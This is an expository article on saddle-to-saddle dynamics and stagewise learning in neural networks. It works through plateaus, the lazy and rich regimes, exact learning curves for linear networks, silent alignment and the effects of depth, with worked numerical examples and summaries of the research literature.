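# Saddle-to-saddle dynamics and theories of stagewise learning in neural networks

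## Plateaus, saddle points and the size of the starting weights

In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, a neural network's error stays nearly constant for a long stretch of training, drops quickly and then levels off again, sometimes several times. The name comes from the usual explanation, which is that during each flat stretch, or plateau, the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) are close to a saddle point, where the slope of the error is zero but moving in some direction would still lower it. When the weights leave the saddle point, the network learns part of the solution, and the weights then approach another saddle point. Mathematicians have proved that this sequence occurs in a few very simple networks, and have proved parts of it for some others. For the networks in everyday use, it is mostly a hypothesis supported by some measurements.

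A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by weights and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over the training data. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly computing the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and moving every weight a small step downhill. The learning rate sets the size of the step. If the learning rate shrinks toward zero while the number of steps grows to match, the path becomes a smooth curve along which each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. This idealisation is called gradient flow, and most of the theorems in this subject concern it. One unit of time in gradient flow corresponds to 100 steps of gradient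 descent at a learning rate of 0.01.

### A loss with two weights

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and no nonlinear function. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the task is to multiply by some positive number s. Apart from a constant, the loss is (s − ab)²/2, and gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Both rates are zero wherever ab = s, where the loss is also zero. They are also zero at a = b = 0, where the loss is s²/2 and the network has learned nothing. Moving both weights a little in the same direction from the origin makes ab positive and lowers the loss, while moving them in opposite directions makes ab negative and raises it. The loss surface there is shaped like a mountain pass, so the origin is a saddle point.

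Progress near the saddle is slow because the slope is proportional to the distance from it. While ab is tiny, the equations reduce to da/dt ≈ sb and db/dt ≈ sa. The sum a + b then grows like e^(st) and the difference a − b shrinks like e^(−st), so the two weights soon become almost equal. If they start exactly opposite, they converge to the saddle, but a random start has zero probability of meeting this condition. Theweights take a time of about (1/s) ln(r/ε) to grow from a small starting size ε to a fixed size r, and this time increases without limit as ε goes to zero.

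With s = 1 and both weights starting at 0.01, the product ab reaches half its target at time 4.6. If both start at 0.0001, it takes until 9.2. In both cases, ab takes about 2.2 units of time to rise from a tenth of the target to nine tenths. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the plateau but hardly change how long the drop in the loss takes, which is why so much of the theory works in the limit of vanishing starting weights.

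Adding a third layer makes the escape much slower. For the loss (s − abc)²/2 with three equal weights, each weight grows at a rate of about s times its square, and the escape time is roughly 1/(sε). With s = 1, that is about 100 for a start at 0.01 and 10,000 for a start at 0.0001. The curvature of the loss at the origin is now zero in every direction, so the usual second-derivative test cannot identify a direction that lowers the loss. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, derived the same laws for networks of any width that have no nonlinear functions. The escape time grows like the logarithm of 1/ε with two layers, and like ε to the power −(L − 2) with L layers when L exceeds two. Real training stops when the computing budget runs out, so whatever has not emerged by then is missing from the final model, as Rawal and DeWeese (2026) point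 out in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*.

### Singular values and rank

A network with several inputs and outputs and no nonlinear functions multiplies its input by a matrix, and a set of numbers replaces the single number s. Consider the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), stretching it by 3, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, which is a stretch by 1. The two input directions are at right angles, and so are the two output directions. Every matrix can be described this way, although in general the output directions differ from the input directions. The stretching factors, here 3 and 1, are called singular values, and each matched pair of input and output directions is called a mode.

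Rank is the number of modes with a nonzero singular value, so this matrix has rank two. Dropping the weaker mode leaves a rank-one matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), whose outputs both depend only on the sum of the inputs. When a two-layer network is trained to learn the full matrix from uncorrelated inputs with unit variance, its loss (half the sum of squared errors) is 5 if it outputs zero, 0.5 if it computes only the stronger mode, and 0 if it computes both. The states with loss 5 and 0.5 correspond to saddles, and a network started from very small weights passes near the first and then the second. The next section uses exact learning curves to explain why.

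### Lazy and rich training

Large starting weights can remove the plateau. In the two-weight example with s = 1, suppose a starts at 10 and b at 0. The output is zero and the loss is 1/2, as at the saddle, but the loss now falls steeply as b increases. The error shrinks exponentially at a rate of about 100, while b rises to just under 0.1 and a moves only from 10 to 10.0005. If both weights start at 0.01 instead, each must grow a hundredfold.

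These are small versions of the lazy and rich regimes. In the lazy regime, the weights barely move and the network's features, the quantities its hidden units compute, stay as they were. In the rich regime, the features change. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare the lazy regime to elastic deformation, in which a small force stretches a material without changing its internal structure, and the rich regime to plastic deformation, in which a larger force rearranges that structure. They also repeat a 2019 experiment by Chizat and colleagues, in which a network of 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. When the output was multiplied by 0.1, the neurons' weights grew a great deal and gathered around the three target directions. When it was multiplied by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved.

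The main result of *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) is that the size of the starting weights controls the transition between the regimes ("kernel" is another word for lazy). The start at (10, 0) is uneven as well as large, and Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) stress in *From Lazy to Rich* that a difference in scale between layers can produce lazy training even when the weights are small overall. They associate lazy training with exponential learning curves and rich training with S-shaped ones. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) constructed starts from which a linear network's loss falls exponentially while the network still reaches the low-rank solution typical of the rich regime.

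Jacot and colleagues describe the contrast in terms of distances to solutions and saddles. The point (10, 0) is about 0.1 from a perfect solution and 10 from the saddle, while the point (0.01, 0.01) is 1.4 from the nearest solution and 0.014 from the saddle. They proved that a similar contrast holds for wide linear networks with random weights. Training begins very near a solution and far from every saddle if the variance of the starting weights shrinks more slowly than one over the width, and near a saddle and far from every solution if it shrinks faster.

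When Zhang and colleagues gradually increased the size of the random starting weights in linear networks and a simplified attention model, the plateaus became shorter and the training path passed farther from the saddles. At intermediate sizes, the plateaus were faint, but the networks still learned simpler solutions before more complex ones.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers knew about plateaus well before anyone proposed a sequence of saddles. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla used methods from statistical physics to follow a "student" network as it learned to imitate a "teacher" network from a stream of fresh examples. In their main example, each network had three hidden units. Each student unit quickly came to resemble all three teacher units equally, and the error plateaued. This state is unstable, so tiny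 differences present at the start grew until each student unit matched one teacher unit, and the error then fell toward zero.

The initial resemblance between any student unit and any teacher unit was at most 10⁻¹² here, and the plateau lasted as long as differences of that size took to grow. The two-weight example had the same kind of delay but a different small quantity; here the student's weights did not start out especially small. All three units also specialised together, so a single drop in the error reflected three changes inside the network.

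In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada argue that such saddles and plateaus arise because hidden units are interchangeable. They also found that, in the limit of a low learning rate, the plateaus disappear under natural gradient descent, a variant of gradient descent that corrects each step for how strongly the weights affect the output. Plateaus therefore depend on the training method as well as the task.

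Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, traced plateaus to redundant units. Their theorem, which a later section covers, shows that the best solution of a smaller network reappears inside a larger one as a line of points with zero slope. In a simulation, they deliberately placed a network with three hidden units close to such a line, where two of the units were near-copies of each other. The error decreased very slowly for about 50,000 passes through the data, then fell steeply as the two units separated. Because the placement was deliberate, the simulation shows that redundancy can cause a plateau, but not how often it does so in ordinary training. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, study a two-neuron version of this model and still describe the general causes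 of plateaus as unclear.

Jacot and colleagues named this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics in 2021. They conjectured that deep linear networks trained from vanishingly small weights visit a series of saddles of increasing rank, and they proved the first transition, from the origin to a saddle of rank one.

### Three questions for every case

Some researchers hope to audit a network by saving copies of its weights during training and examining what changed between them. They can concentrate on a few of those copies only if new structure forms in short, visible steps, rather than gradually or out of sight. Whether a theory of stages supports that hope depends on three separate matters.

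A change is discrete if it is short compared with the gap to the next one, so a steep curve alone is not enough. Two independent copies of the two-weight problem, with strengths 3 and 1 and all weights starting at 0.01, reach the halfway point at times 1.7 and 4.6. Their drops last about 0.7 and 2.2, so the stages are distinct, though not widely separated. With strengths 1.1 and 1, the halfway points are 4.2 and 4.6 and each drop lasts about 2, so the two drops merge into one smooth decline. The starting weights would have to shrink to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ before the gap matched the length of a drop.

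Experimenters can in principle record every weight, activation and gradient during training, as Simon and colleagues point out, but it is hard to know what to compute from the record to detect change during a plateau. In the small example, the loss falls by only 2 per cent while both weights grow tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1. A plot of the logarithm of the weights over the same period is a straight line, with no distinct event. Saad and Solla found something similar in their student network, where the units began to specialise in a way that left the error unchanged to first approximation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plateau might one day serve as a sign that the network is computing something a narrower network could compute. That would require knowing that their list of possible resting points is complete, which they leave open.

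The change after a plateau may add a new computation or only strengthen an existing one. In the two-weight example, the network multiplies its input by 0.0001 at the start and by 1 at the end. The loss plateaus and then drops sharply, but only the strength of the operation changes. By contrast, when two nearly identical units separate and take on different roles, the network can compute something that it could not compute while they were copies. Leaving a saddle does not always improve the network. Maleknia and Sato conjecture that, with noisy data, training also passes saddles near the best solution, then leaves them and fits the noise.

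## A two-layer linear network that learns one mode at a time

The two-weight network of the previous section has only one number to learn. A network with several inputs and outputs has several modes to learn, and its weights interfere with one another, so its modes might not follow the same S-shaped curve. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found a family of starting weights for which each mode follows that curve exactly. Their solution gives the time at which each mode emerges, so we can also use it to work out when two steps are far enough apart to count as separate.

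### From matrices to modes

The network multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to get the activity of its hidden units, and multiplies that by a matrix W₂ to get its output. Saxe and colleagues assume whitened inputs, meaning that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Only one property of the data then affects training. This is the matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of target output i and input j. The loss is smallest when the network's overall map W₂W₁ equals C, and gradient flow is

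dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁)

dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. Each layer changes at a rate equal to the remaining error times the other layer.

The next step is to measure inputs and outputs along the modes of C instead of along the original coordinates. For mode i, with strength sᵢ, let the vector aᵢ hold the weights from the mode's input direction to the hidden units, and let bᵢ hold the weights from the hidden units to its output direction. The network currently gives this mode a strength of aᵢ·bᵢ, the sum of the products of matching entries. In these coordinates,

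daᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ) bᵢ − Σ (aᵢ·bⱼ) bⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other modes j. The equation for bᵢ is the same with a and b exchanged. The first term makes aᵢ and bᵢ grow and turn toward each other until their product reaches sᵢ. The sum describes competition: aᵢ·bⱼ is the amount by which an input from mode i leaks into the output of mode j, and the sum pushes the vectors apart until the leaks disappear.

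Competition makes the equations hard to solve from an arbitrary start, so Saxe and colleagues chose starting weights that remove it. They gave each mode its own direction among the hidden units, at right angles to all the others, and pointed both aᵢ and bᵢ along it. Every leak is then zero and stays zero. These weights lie on an invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves once on it. Each mode can now be described by the lengths a and b of its two vectors, which follow the two-weight equations, da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab). Choosing these starting weights requires knowing the modes of C in advance, which an ordinary random start does not.

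### The learning curve of one mode

Both a² and b² change at the rate 2ab(s − ab), so a² − b² stays constant during training. Saxe and colleagues trace this to a symmetry of the loss. Multiplying a by some factor and dividing b by the same factor leaves ab, and hence the loss, unchanged.

Now let u = ab be the strength the network has learned so far. The product rule gives du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start equal, they stay equal, a² + b² is 2u, and

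du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The factor u makes growth slow while the network has learned little, and the factor s − u stops the growth at the target. Integrating from a starting value u₀ gives

t = (1/2s) ln[ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ]

and solving for u gives the S-shaped curve

u(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀).

For small u₀, the mode is half learned after about (1/2s) ln(s/u₀), and it takes 2.2/s to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its target. Stronger modes therefore start rising earlier and rise faster.

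This ordering depends on the second layer. In a single-layer network the corresponding equation is du/dt = s − u, so every mode converges at the same rate whatever its strength, as Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) point out in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*. A large imbalance between two layers has much the same effect. If a² − b² = λ, the general equation becomes du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²)(s − u). When λ is much larger than s, the square root is nearly constant and the error of every mode decays like e^(−|λ|t), a limit that Dominé and colleagues proved. The lazy start at (10, 0) in the previous section has λ = 100, which is why its error shrank at a rate of about 100. Small random weights keep λ small, so the S-shaped curve applies to them.

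### A test with 32 patterns

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on networks that did not start on the special manifold. Their training set had 32 uncorrelated input patterns, each paired with 1,000 features. They generated the features from a five-level binary tree whose 32 leaves were the patterns. Each feature's value passed down the tree and flipped with probability 0.1 at each branch, so patterns on nearby branches shared most of their features. The strongest modes in such data correspond to the broadest divisions of the tree, and the weaker modes to finer distinctions.

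They trained a linear network with 32 hidden units from small random weights, and a second network with tanh hidden units. (Tanh is an S-shaped function that is almost a straight line near zero.) For seven of the modes, ranging from the strongest to the 31st, they plotted the learned strength over time beside the formula's prediction with u₀ = 10⁻⁶. A mode's strength has no exact definition in the tanh network, so there they used the correlation between the network's outputs and its inputs along the mode's two directions.

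Both networks learned the modes in the predicted order and along similar S-shaped curves. Over 100 random starts, the researchers measured how far the time at which each mode was half learned differed from the formula's prediction. They attributed the delays to competition between modes, which the special start excludes, and in the tanh network also to the flattening of the tanh function. The linear network's match is good evidence that the special start is a convenience and does not cause the steps. The tanh network's match is weaker evidence, because a tanh network with small weights is almost linear. Saxe and colleagues expected the agreement to depend on the problem.

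### How far apart the steps are

For the matrix with modes of strength 3 and 1 from the previous section, training from small weights passes near two saddles, the state with neither mode and then the state with only the strong one. The state with only the weak mode is a saddle too, but a network with a small and equal start never comes near it, because the strong mode always grows faster. (If the network had only one hidden unit, it would have room for one mode and would stop after learning the strong one.)

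How visible this is in the loss depends on the values used. The table lists times computed from the formula for three cases. A value of u₀ = 10⁻⁶ corresponds to initial weights of 0.001, and u₀ = 0.01 to initial weights of 0.1.

| Starting value u₀ | Strengths | Half learned at | Rise from 10 to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 and 1 | 2.49 and 6.91 | 2.12 to 2.85, and 5.81 to 8.01 |
| 0.01 | 3 and 1 | 0.95 and 2.30 | 0.58 to 1.32, and 1.20 to 3.40 |
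| 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 and 1 | 6.32 and 6.91 | 5.32 to 7.32, and 5.81 to 8.01 |

In the first case the rises last 0.73 and 2.20, with a gap of almost 3 between them. During the gap the network computes little more than the strong mode, and the loss stays close to 0.5. In the second case the weak mode begins to rise before the strong one has finished. The loss passes 0.5 without levelling off, so the loss curve is a single drop with a bend in it. In the third case the starting weights are as small as in the first, but the two rises overlap for most of their length.

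Separate steps therefore require both a small starting value u₀ and a sufficient gap between the singular values, and the required u₀ shrinks rapidly as the gap narrows. If the weaker mode has strength 1, the formula gives the largest u₀ at which the stronger mode passes 90 per cent before the weaker one reaches 10 per cent. This is about 0.007 when the stronger mode has strength 3, 0.0007 for strength 2, and 0.000008 for strength 1.5. For strength 1.1, as the previous section showed, u₀ must be far smaller.

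Gissin and colleagues defined incremental learning in just this way, by asking whether the first mode can almost finish before the second has changed much. They proved that in a two-layer model the required starting value shrinks exponentially as the ratio of the two strengths approaches one. The same holds for ordinary gradient descent with a small enough learning rate. Their conclusion was that incremental learning is possible in such shallow models but hard to see in practice. (With three or more layers the requirement is much milder, as the next section explains.)

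Modes with similar strengths are the hardest to learn one at a time. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, quantified this for a symmetric problem in which the second layer is the transpose of the first, so each mode again obeys du/dt = 2u(s − u). They calculated time windows during which the network's map stays within a chosen error of the target's best rank-one approximation, its best rank-two approximation and so on. For strengths 3 and 1, u₀ = 10⁻⁶ and an allowed error of 0.1, their rank-one window runs from 3.05 to 5.76. They guarantee a window for every rank only if the initialization is small enough for the pair of neighbouring singular values whose ratio is closest to one. These windows would help someone stop training at a chosen rank, but calculating them requires the target's singular values.

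### Random starts and silent alignment

With random starting weights, the vectors aᵢ and bᵢ point in arbitrary directions, but the simulations still followed the formula closely because the weights turn toward the useful directions while they are tiny.

A network with two inputs and one hidden unit is enough to show this. Suppose the target is s times the first input, and the second input is irrelevant. Call the input weights w₁ and w₂ and the output weight b. While all three are small,

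dw₁/dt ≈ sb

db/dt ≈ sw₁

dw₂/dt = −b²w₂ ≈ 0

If all three weights start at ε, then w₁ grows like εe^(st) while w₂ stays near ε. For any small ε, the angle between the hidden unit's input weights and the useful direction falls from 45 degrees to about 3 degrees by time 3/s. With s = 1 and ε = 0.001, the loss has fallen by less than 0.1 per cent at that point, and the network does not reach half its target until time 6.9. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the angle again reaches 3 degrees at time 3, but the network does not reach half its target until time 13.8.

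The general reason is that close to the saddle at the origin, every weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weights. Making all the starting weights ten times smaller therefore makes the whole early path ten times smaller without changing any angles, so the time needed to turn does not depend on ε. The loss depends on the absolute size of the weights, so it falls only after the logarithmic escape time derived in the previous section.

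Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, named this silent alignment. They analysed a two-layer linear network with one output and whitened inputs, and found that alignment takes a time of about 1/s, whereas the loss begins to fall at a time proportional to (1/s) ln(s/σ²), where σ sets the scale of the random starting weights. They tracked alignment in other networks using the tangent kernel, a table of how much a gradient step on one example changes the output for another. They trained a two-layer network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The kernel had aligned with the correct labels by about time 50 and then kept its direction, while the loss began to move only at about time 300.

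The same mechanism appears in *When Both Layers Learn* (2026), in a proof about ReLU networks that learn a linear function from noisy data. In the proof, small starting weights let the target's signal dominate the early gradient. One neuron's input weights then align approximately with the target direction, and another's with the opposite direction, in a number of steps inversely proportional to the target's size.

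When there are several modes, alignment is silent only if the weakest mode has aligned before the loss starts to fall for the strongest one. Atanasov and colleagues express this by requiring 1/s for the weakest mode to be much smaller than (1/s) ln(s/u₀) for the strongest. For strengths 3 and 1, the two sides are 1 and 5.0 when u₀ is 10⁻⁶, but 1 and 1.9 when u₀ is 0.01. An initialization that is too large for separate steps can therefore also be too large for alignment to finish before the loss starts to fall.

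### Two timescales, proved for a random start

Atanasov and colleagues said that they had favoured transparency over rigour in their derivation. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, have since proved that the two timescales exist for a random start with any number of modes. They set the second layer to zero and gave the first layer random directions at right angles to one another, with a squared length of 2ρ in each direction. This start contains no information about the data. It is still a special one, because an ordinary random matrix has directions of unequal size. It also assumes fewer hidden units than inputs. (With at least as many hidden units as inputs, a start of this form leaves no directions to learn: earlier work had shown that they stay frozen from the beginning.)

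Martin and colleagues' results for a network of fixed size concern the limit in which ρ goes to zero. In this limit, at any fixed time, the network's map shrinks in proportion to ρ and the loss keeps its starting value, but the map's directions have already begun to match C's. The squared distance between the space spanned by the map's k strongest directions and the space spanned by C's k strongest directions is at most a constant times e^(−2gt), where g is the gap between the k-th singular value of C and the next one.

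The gap has a large effect here too. With strengths 3 and 1, the bound for the strongest direction shrinks like e^(−4t) and is negligible by the time the first mode emerges, at about t = 2.5. With strengths 1.1 and 1, it shrinks like e^(−0.2t) and is still at 28 per cent of its initial value when the first mode is half learned, at about t = 6.3. If C has no other modes, the gap below the second mode is 1, so the bound for the plane containing both modes shrinks like e^(−2t). A network with two nearly equal modes can therefore find the right plane long before it separates the two directions within it.

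The loss moves on the later timescale. Martin and colleagues looked at times t = c ln(1/ρ), with c fixed as ρ goes to zero. In this limit, the network has fully learned every mode with a singular value above 1/(2c), and every weaker mode is still at zero. Modes of strength 3 and 1 switch on at c = 1/6 and c = 1/2, which agrees with the leading term of Saxe and colleagues' formula. The waits grow like ln(1/ρ) but the duration of each switch does not grow, so for a fixed matrix C, any two unequal singular values give separate steps once ρ is small enough. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that others had already described this sequence of saddles in two-layer linear networks. At finite size, they mainly add an explanation of how the directions align beforehand. They also show that the steps merge when the number of modes grows with the size of the network, which a later section covers.

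The loss alone is "a poor clock" for learning, as Martin and colleagues put it, because much of the learning can be over before the loss changes at all. They add that someone who adjusts the learning rate by watching the loss may disturb the alignment without noticing. An observer who knows C could follow the alignment directly, but would see a distance shrinking smoothly, with no clear point at which the directions are settled. Computing the exact rank of the network's map would not help either, because it has its final value from the start of training, and each later step only raises a singular value that was tiny but not zero. An observer would have to choose a threshold below which to treat a singular value as zero.

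The most important assumption is that the inputs are whitened. When inputs are correlated, the weights first turn toward the directions of C, but the directions of the best solution also depend on the input correlations and are generally different. Atanasov and colleagues showed that the weights must then turn a second time, while the loss is falling. In their experiments with 1,000 small colour photographs, a ReLU network's kernel settled early if the inputs were nearly whitened. With more strongly correlated inputs, the kernel was still changing direction as the loss fell, and the loss followed a mixture of timescales instead of a single S-shaped curve. Martin and colleagues note that for correlated inputs even the order of learning may depend on the path that training takes, in which case nobody could predict it from the data alone.

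Evidence that larger networks organise their layers this way is also limited. In the decoupled start, the output directions of one layer match the input directions of the next. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found no such match between neighbouring layers of larger networks at the start of training. A weak match appeared among the strongest directions soon afterwards, then faded.

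## Deeper linear networks started from small random weights

Extra layers lengthen the wait at the first saddle and make the later steps easier to tell apart. Both effects follow from a short extension of the two-layer formula, which again assumes special initial weights. For ordinary random initial weights, mathematicians have proved how a deep linear network takes its first step, but how it takes the later steps is still a conjecture.

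### The effect of depth

Take L layers with one weight each, all equal to a, so that the network multiplies its input by u = a^L. The slope of the loss with respect to one weight is minus the error times the product of the other weights, so da/dt = a^(L−1)(s − u). The chain rule then gives

du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u).

With two layers, this is the previous section's equation. With three layers the power of u is 4/3, and it approaches 2 as the network gets deeper. A higher power of a small number is smaller, so u grows more slowly from a small start in deeper networks. Gissin and colleagues proved that each mode of a wide deep network obeys the same equation, up to a change in the unit of time. They assumed that every layer starts as the same small multiple of the identity matrix and that the target matrix is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues.

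The first two columns of numbers below come from solving this equation for s = 1 with every weight starting at 0.01. The last column gives the largest starting weight at which a mode of strength 1.1 passes 90 per cent of its target before a mode of strength 1 reaches 10 per cent of its own.

| Layers | Half learned at | Rise from 10 to 90 per cent | Largest starting weight for separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
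| 2 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 3 | 99 | 2.0 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 1.8 | 0.16 |

These waits follow the logarithmic and power-law escape times from the first section. Making the starting weights ten times smaller adds 2.3 time units to the two-layer wait but multiplies the three-layer wait by 10 and the four-layer wait by 100. The contrast in the table is partly due to the starting product, which is smaller for three weights of 0.01 than for two. If the product starts at 10⁻⁶ in every case, the waits are 6.9, 99 and 500 for two, three and four layers.

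The wait before each mode emerges explains the last column. At every depth this wait is inversely proportional to the mode's strength, so the mode of strength 1.1 emerges about 9 per cent sooner than the mode of strength 1. Each rise lasts about 2 time units, so the two rises separate once the wait reaches about 20. A three-layer network reaches that wait with initial weights of 0.045, but a two-layer network needs extremely small ones, because its wait grows only logarithmically as the initial weights shrink.

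Gissin and colleagues proved the general version. As the ratio r of the two strengths approaches 1, the required starting value of u shrinks only like (r − 1)^(L/(L−2)), rather than exponentially as it does with two layers. They concluded that incremental learning can arise from realistic starting weights in deeper models. But training is slow. The four-layer network in the table would need about 500,000 gradient descent steps at a learning rate of 0.01 to learn half of a single mode.

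### Where a random start lies

Jacot and colleagues dropped the special start and drew every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance w^(−γ), where w is the number of neurons in each hidden layer. They calculated how fast the distances from such a start to the nearest solution and the nearest saddle change as w grows.

If γ is below 1, the distance to a solution shrinks like w^(−(1−γ)(L−1)/2) and the distance to a saddle grows like w^((1−γ)/2). If γ is above 1, the distance to a saddle shrinks like w^(−(γ−1)/2), while the distance to a solution stays roughly constant. At γ = 1 neither distance changes much with width. (The theorem excludes values of γ below 1 − 1/L, for which the network's initial output would grow without limit as the network widens.)

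The starting point can be closer to another saddle than to the origin. In a network with at least three layers, the gradient is zero whenever the first and last layers are zero, whatever the other weights are. Consider four layers, 100 neurons in each hidden layer, ten inputs, ten outputs and γ = 2, so that a typical weight is about 0.01. With 22,000 weights, the network starts about 1.5 from the origin, but only about 0.45 from the saddle where the first and last layers are zero and the other weights are unchanged.

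Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks with widths of 10, 100 and 1,000 in each regime, using ten random starts per width. When γ was below 1, the plateaus disappeared as the networks widened. At γ = 1, they lasted about as long at width 1,000 as at width 100. When γ was above 1, the plateaus grew longer as width increased.

The regimes also led to different solutions. Another experiment tested matrix completion, in which networks had to fill in a 30 by 30 matrix of rank one from 20 per cent of its entries. Networks with γ below 1 ended with almost full rank, and on the hidden entries they did no better than a network that always outputs zero. Networks with γ well above 1 came close to recovering the whole matrix. Training that starts near a saddle takes longer, but it can find structure that lazy training does not.

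### The first escape

For their main theorem, Jacot and colleagues fixed the width and multiplied random initial weights by a factor α that goes to zero. The starting point then approaches the origin, and the question is which direction the weights take when they leave it.

Close to the origin, the loss differs from its value at the origin by a term that contains each layer once. This term falls fastest when all the layers have rank one and equal size, the first layer responds to the input direction of the strongest mode, and the last layer's output lies along that mode's output direction. For a general loss, these are the modes of the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's overall map, taken where that map is zero. With squared error and whitened inputs, they are the modes of the previous section's matrix C. An escape path is a gradient-flow curve that converges to the saddle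 when followed backwards in time, and an optimal escape path leaves the saddle as fast as possible.

On an optimal escape path, a network of any width computes what a network with one neuron per hidden layer would compute. Each of those neurons is usually a mixture of all the real neurons in its layer, because rotating the hidden layers of a linear network leaves its output unchanged. The new component therefore appears only in the singular values of the weight matrices, and inspecting individual neurons would not reveal one that switches on.

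The theorem requires the strongest mode to be strictly stronger than the rest. Then, as α goes to zero, the training path after a wait that depends on α converges to an optimal escape path. It therefore passes arbitrarily close to the point where the one-neuron network would come to rest. That point is a saddle of rank one if one mode is not enough to solve the task and the network is wide enough.

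This holds with probability 1 for two or three layers, and with probability at least 1/2 for more. In deeper networks, it is hard to rule out that training stalls at the origin or at a saddle connected to it, such as the one where the outer layers are zero. The bound of 1/2 comes from a symmetry argument. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so training that starts with a loss slightly below the saddle's cannot end there. Reversing the sign of one layer turns a starting point with a loss slightly above the saddle's into one with a loss slightly below it. Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the probability is 1 at every depth.

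The standard way to study a saddle is to replace the gradient with its linear approximation, but in networks with more than two layers that approximation is zero at the origin, so their proof needed a new tool. They showed that the fast escape paths of the loss correspond one to one with those of a higher-order approximation, and that matching paths leave the saddle at the same speed.

### The later saddles

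After a deep linear network with squared error learns its first mode, it cannot settle in a poor local minimum, because none exist. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that every critical point of the loss is either a global minimum or a saddle. *The Thalweg and the Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Networks without Hessians* (2026) adds that a continuous path of decreasing loss leads from each saddle to a global minimum, and constructs such paths partly from pieces along which the rank increases. Neither result establishes that gradient flow follows such a path.

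Jacot and colleagues conjecture that, in the limit of vanishing starting weights, the whole training path becomes a chain of gradient-flow curves. The first curve would run from the origin to a saddle that a network with one neuron per hidden layer could reach, the second from there to one that a network with two could reach, and so on until the loss cannot fall further. The chain would be the same for every start, apart from a random rotation of the hidden layers.

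They name two obstacles to a proof. The first is that the weights might approach the second saddle along a bad direction and then fail to escape as expected. In the two-weight example of the first section, starting with exactly opposite weights is bad in this way because it leads straight into the saddle. The randomness of the starting weights rules out bad directions at the origin, but by the time the weights reach the second saddle, earlier training has determined their direction of approach. Adding a little random noise near each saddle would solve this problem, but it would also change the training method.

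The other obstacle arises only in networks with more than two layers. At the rank-one saddle, the loss curves upward along some of the directions that adjust the mode already learned, but it is flat to high order along the directions that would add a new one. The loss has no curvature at the origin, so the theory of escape paths from the origin does not carry over directly to the rank-one saddle.

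The evidence for the full chain is therefore experimental. Jacot and colleagues trained a network with four layers, width 100 and γ = 2 to complete a 10 by 10 matrix of rank three. Before reaching its final value, the loss showed three plateaus, one near the origin and one near each of two further saddles. They computed the predicted chain by training networks with one, two and then three neurons per hidden layer. In a two-dimensional projection, the path of the large network stayed close to this chain. The initial weights were 1.5 from the origin, so the pattern appeared well outside the limit that the conjecture describes. However, this is a single small example, and the projection can hide differences in other directions.

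### Greedy low-rank learning

The conjectured chain amounts to an algorithm that tries the simplest kind of solution first. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, had already described one of this kind, which they called greedy low-rank learning. Their setting is the symmetric two-layer problem from the previous section, in which the network computes W = UUᵀ. The loss can be any smooth convex (bowl-shaped) function of W, including one that depends on only some of its entries. The algorithm runs as follows:

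1. Start with W = 0 and no columns in U.
2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to W, and find the direction in which adding a small rank-one piece would lower the loss fastest. If no such piece lowers the loss, stop.
3. Add a tiny column to U along that direction.
4. Run gradient descent on all the columns of U until it comes to rest, then return to step 2.

In step 4, the old columns move along with the new one. This makes little difference when the network is trained on the whole target matrix, because the best rank-two approximation contains the best rank-one approximation. If some entries are missing, the rank-two solution might not contain the rank-one solution, so a later stage can revise what an earlier stage learned. Comparing the network before and after such a stage would show a changed old component as well as a new one.

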